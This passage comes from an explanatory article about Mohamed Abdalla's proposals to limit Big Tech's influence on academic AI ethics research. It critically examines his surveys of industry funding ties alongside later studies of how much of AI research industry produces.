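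His most ambitious proposal for universities is a department of AI ethics separate from computer science, as bioethics is separate from medicine. Nobody in it could have a financial relationship with the companies. Computer scientists could still take industry money for work on technical problems, which the brothers consider more acceptable. The proposal does not appear in the September 2020 preprint, but Abdalla was recommending it by November.

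He also suggested to Williams that a central body manage industry funding for elite universities. This would make it harder for a company to reward a particular researcher, though the company could still threaten to withdraw all its money. Abdalla thought such a body was possible but was "not an optimist", because many senior computer scientists have close ties to industry. Princeton CITP's *The tech industry controls CS conference funding. What are the dangers?* also argues that separating the field from company money would be difficult in practice, because so much of its research depends on that money.

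Replacing that money would take public funding. Abdalla blames the shortage of such funding partly on technology companies that he thinks do not pay their fair share of tax.

### Regulation and the race with China

Abdalla also wants governments to regulate the companies themselves. He doubts that rules for specific technologies would work, because the technologies change too quickly. In 2021 he told The Register that he expected governments to eventually create an expert regulator with the power to inspect companies' secret algorithms and data, but he feared that industry would co-opt it. He thought the European Union might be ready to act, but Canadian and American regulators were too afraid of harming a profitable industry.

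Opponents of regulation often argue that it would slow American companies down and let China win a race to build powerful AI. Abdalla calls this "the Eric Schmidt argument". In the podcast he offered possible replies without saying which he believed. One was that if AI matters that much to national security, governments should take more control of it, since nobody would leave private multinationals to race each other to a nuclear weapon.

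He also pointed out that technology companies oppose limits on hiring foreign researchers, while the US space industry accepts strict ones. If the companies believed their own warnings about China, he argued, they would want similar limits. His interviewer, Lucas Perry, suggested that a company could consistently support rules against stealing its secrets while opposing rules that slowed it down. Abdalla answered by returning to the hiring of foreign researchers, but he did not address the possible objection that companies need them to stay ahead of China.

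## What do his counts of industry ties show?

Abdalla has helped count the ties between academic AI research and companies three times, in papers published in 2021, 2023 and 2024. Each count used a different list of companies and a different definition of a tie, so the percentages can't be read as a trend.

### Professors at four universities

For the Grey Hoodie paper, the brothers listed the 267 tenure-track research professors of computer science at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. They searched the professors' websites and CVs for links to 14 companies: Alibaba, Amazon, Apple, Element AI, Facebook, Google, Huawei, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Samsung and Uber. They chose these companies through discussions and a vote with people outside the project. The list leaves out Adobe, Oracle, Netflix and other large firms, so the counts are conservative.

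Direct funding meant a grant or award from one of the 14 companies at any point in a professor's career. Industry ties also included company funding for graduate study and any company job, even an internship or some consulting.

Among professors with enough information online, 77 of 149 (52%) had received direct funding and 125 of 148 (84%) had some industry tie. The brothers repeated the count for the 49 professors who had published at least one paper on AI ethics or AI's effects on society between January 2015 and April 2020. Of those with enough information, 19 of 33 (58%) had direct funding and 32 of 33 (97%) had some tie.

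These percentages leave out everyone whose history the brothers could not establish. In the ethics group, 19 professors had direct funding, 14 did not and 16 were unknown. The true share is therefore between 39% (19 of 49), if none of the 16 had direct funding, and 71% (35 of 49), if all of them did. The last column of the table gives this range for each group.

| Group and measure | Yes | No | Unknown | Share of known cases | Possible range |
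|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All professors, direct funding | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% | 29–73% |
| AI professors, direct funding | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% | 36–74% |
| Ethics group, direct funding | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% | 39–71% |
| All professors, any tie | 125 | 23 | 119 | 84% | 47–91% |
| AI professors, any tie | 75 | 10 | 50 | 88% | 56–93% |
| Ethics group, any tie | 32 | 1 | 16 | 97% | 65–98% |

So the survey shows that most of the ethics group had some industry tie, since the lowest possible figure is 65%, but not that most had taken direct funding. The top of each range may be too low, because the brothers treated every published CV as complete, so a professor who left a Google award off a CV would count as a "no".

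The share of professors with direct funding was 58% both in the ethics group and among AI professors as a whole. The brothers included this comparison because they suspected that Big Tech's general interest in AI might explain the result. The gap between the ethics group and all computer scientists amounts to two people, since the ethics figure would also have been 52% with 17 funded professors instead of 19. The gap looks larger in the brothers' bar chart because its axis starts at 40%, as they note in the caption.

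They also overstated the result when they wrote that 58% of AI ethics faculty "are looking to Big Tech for money". That 58% would include a professor who won one Microsoft award 20 years ago and has since written a single ethics paper. The survey shows how common past funding was, but not how many professors depended on it or were still applying for it.

The published tables contain a few errors. In the breakdown of AI professors with any tie, the Stanford and Berkeley rows repeat those of the ethics group, so the four universities add up to 61 professors instead of 75. The total of 75 is probably right, because it implies 135 AI professors, the same number as in the direct-funding count. In the list of funders, Microsoft's figures for the four universities add up to 24 instead of 25, and IBM's to 14 instead of 13. Google was well ahead of both with 44.

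The brothers also examined commentaries on AI and society in the journals *Nature* and *Science*. Of the 17 they found, 10 (59%) had at least one author with a past or present financial tie to Big Tech.

Other researchers have since repeated these numbers without stating their limits. A caption in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* applies the figure for any industry tie to academic computer scientists in general, although the brothers had warned that four elite universities could not represent all academics. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* reports the 10 commentaries out of 17 as 59% of the papers on AI's social implications in "top AI journals".

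### A whole field

In *The Elephant in the Room*, Abdalla, Wahle and colleagues (2023) studied the whole of NLP rather than four departments. They took 78,187 papers published between 1965 and 2022 from the ACL Anthology, the field's main online archive. They then used software to search the authors' affiliations for the 100 largest technology companies on the New York Stock Exchange. The share of papers with at least one author from these companies rose from 5% in 2017 to 14% in 2022. At EMNLP, one of the field's biggest conferences, the share was about one in four by 2019–2021.

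The 14% is probably too low. The list of companies excludes OpenAI, which was on the brothers' 2021 list, and Hugging Face because neither trades on a stock exchange. It may also omit some large companies outside the United States. Because it covers only recently large companies, it leaves out firms that employed many researchers in the 1990s and have since shrunk, which could exaggerate the growth over several decades. This omission affects the jump after 2017 much less.

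Affiliations don't show grants or internships, so the team also looked up individual authors. They picked one at random from each paper at ACL 2022, the field's flagship conference, which gave 701 names. Nine asked to be left out and the team could not reach another 11, leaving 681.

Of the faculty members with information online, 66% had received industry funding. The figure was 72% in the United States and 69% in China, but only 38% in Europe. European students were much closer to students elsewhere, with 65% having received company funding or done an internship, compared with 81% of American students. Europe may be becoming more dependent on company money, but one conference is too little evidence to tell.

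Another team member checked the CV readings by repeating them for 20 of the authors. The two readings agreed 85% of the time on whether a person had any company grant, and 71% of the time on internships. They agreed on the exact list of companies only 54% of the time for grants and 43% for internships, so the team mostly reported yes-or-no results. When the readings differed, usually one reader had found a tie and the other had found no information, which suggests that the team missed more ties than it wrongly recorded. The check covered only 20 CVs, though, and the 66% again leaves out everyone without information online.

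Abdalla and colleagues cite the Grey Hoodie survey as support for their funding results, but the two studies are not fully independent. Abdalla was first author of both, and Saif Mohammad, whom the brothers thanked in 2021 for discussions and for pointing them to news stories, was a co-author in 2023. The 2023 team published the data and code for the automatic count, so others can check that part. They took no position on whether industry's presence was good or bad for the field.

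### Who makes the tools?

A company can influence researchers it neither employs nor pays if they need its products. Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues (2024), in *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?*, tried to measure this dependence. They read 100 papers picked at random from the 829 in the main proceedings of EMNLP 2022 and found that 87 used a pre-trained model, meaning one already trained on a large amount of data, often at great expense. Companies produce nearly all such models.

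For each paper, the team recorded the earlier work that mattered most to it, which meant the models and datasets it used and the best previous results it tried to beat. They found that industry had produced this work at more than three times the expected rate of 13.3%, which was industry's share of the ACL Anthology papers published in 2022.

This comparison is shaky because the 13.3% comes from the 2023 study, which used a list of 100 companies, while Aitken and colleagues counted any for-profit employer. By their definition, 44 of the 100 papers they read had an industry author. Three times 13.3% is about 40%, so much of the excess would disappear if they had used their own sample as the benchmark. Some of the gap between 13% and 44% exists because EMNLP attracts more company researchers than most NLP venues, but that also makes the whole archive a poor benchmark for what EMNLP authors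 would cite.

Popular work is also counted each time it is cited. If 40 papers use the same Google model, it counts 40 times, whereas the expected rate counts each published paper once. The finding that 87 papers used a pre-trained model has neither problem and is the strongest evidence of dependence in the study.

The figure of 44 also depends on counting any paper with at least one industry author as an industry paper. When the team counted only papers with a majority of industry authors, it fell to 23. Most counts of this kind treat a professor with one co-author at Microsoft the same as a team of Microsoft employees, though their positions are very different.

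The team also compared how far papers improved on the previous best results. Industry's average improvement was more than twice academia's in percentage terms but nearly identical in absolute points, because industry's big percentage gains tended to come on tasks where earlier scores were very low. So the study gives only mixed support to the idea that companies' computing power prevents academics from achieving record results.

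"Corporate capture" in the title means a company using its influence to steer research, policy or media coverage. Aitken and colleagues said they had not proved it, which would require showing that researchers would have asked different questions or discussed their results differently without that influence. Without an admission from industry leaders, they suggested comparing periods or branches of NLP in which companies had a large presence with those in which they had a small one.

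### Has industry's share kept growing?

All three counts describe the field before or shortly after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Newer studies mostly suggest that industry's share of papers has stopped rising, though their findings on collaboration differ.

Two of Abdalla's co-authors from 2023, Jan Philip Wahle and Terry Ruas, worked on *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, a study of about 49,800 papers at ten AI conferences. Its industry category included any funder that was neither public nor non-profit, not just Big Tech. The share of papers that acknowledged such funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022, the last year of data.

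Industry-funded papers had a median of 86 citations, against 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers with none. Funding may not have caused this difference, since companies may pick strong researchers. The correlation between funding and citations was weak, at 0.133. The paper states that funding accounts for 13.3% of the variation in citations, but the correct share is the square of the correlation, about 2%.

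Counting acknowledgements misses many industry ties. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) compared journal editors' CVs with funding statements in papers and companies' public lists of award winners. Only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor appeared in those public records. This supports Abdalla's slower method of reading CVs and suggests that the 9% is far below the true figure.

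Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used language models to classify 56,800 papers from five AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. The share of papers with an industry author was higher in 2024 than in 2014, but had fallen noticeably from a peak between 2018 and 2021.

The industry share looks flatter in preprints, which researchers post online before or instead of formal publication. In *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) classified AI preprints from 2021 to 2025. Among those with a known affiliation, 38% had an industry author in 2021 and 35% in 2025. But more than a third of the 2025 preprints had no known affiliation, and when they checked 50 of these by hand, 38% had an industry author. Applying their hand checks to all the preprints with unknown affiliations gives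 an overall industry share of about 35% in 2021 and 36% in 2025, so the apparent fall disappears. They used an OpenAI model to sort the affiliations, which is a small example of the dependence that Aitken and colleagues described.

Two other studies found that joint work between companies and universities has grown. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that the number and share of joint papers at leading conferences had been rising since 2017–2018. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) reports an upward trend in most branches of AI it covers. These results are compatible with a fall in industry's overall share, because companies could be publishing less on their own and more with universities. A share can also fall from its peak and remain well above its 2010 level.

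Repeating the 2023 count today would also miss more NLP research. Jurgens (2026), in *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences*, followed 4,181 established NLP researchers. The share of their papers at NLP venues stayed at nearly 80% until 2020 but fell to 63% by 2025, as they published more at general machine learning conferences.

Papers are only one measure of industry's presence. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites figures from the AI Index, an annual survey of the field, showing that companies produced 90% of notable AI models in 2024. A company that stops publishing its best work may have more influence over academics, because they must then study its models from the outside.

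### Do ties change the findings?

These figures don't show whether scientists with company money reach different conclusions from those without it. Other fields have tested this by comparing studies of the same question. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025), an earlier paper by Bak-Coleman and others, says that research funded by drug and device makers routinely reports better treatment results than other research does. Reviewers with soda-industry money were much more likely than those without it to find no clear link between sugar and obesity. Such differences can arise without bad intentions, as Abdalla argues they can in AI.

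The 2026 social media study comes closer to such a test than Abdalla's counts do. Bak-Coleman and colleagues examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They found that 49% had an author with a recent tie to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft that the journal's rules would cover, but only 20% showed any industry link in the published article. The share with ties again depends on whether papers or authors are counted, because the 21% of individual authors who had a tie were spread across half the papers.

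The team then sorted the papers by topic. Ties were more common than expected in research on how people share misinformation, and less common than expected in research on how the platforms work. This fits Abdalla's argument that company money narrows the questions researchers ask, since work on platforms is more likely to find fault with the companies. But the team could not tell whether the money had changed researchers' interests or had gone to people who were already interested in those topics. They also left differences in findings within a topic to future research.

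Some evidence suggests that industry papers are at least as open as academic ones. Coakley and colleagues checked whether papers gave the details others need to repeat the work, such as code, data and hardware. Over the whole period, they found no systematic difference between academic papers and those with an industry author, and since 2018 the industry papers have done slightly better. In the smaller EMNLP sample, however, 94% of academic papers had released their code, compared with 75% of industry papers.

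A more direct test would be to gather papers that evaluate the same company's products and have readers score how critical the conclusions are, without knowing who wrote or funded the papers. Researchers could then compare the scores for authors with and without ties to that company. They would also need to score the same authors' work from before the funding began, to tell whether the money changed their views or the company chose them because they already agreed with it.
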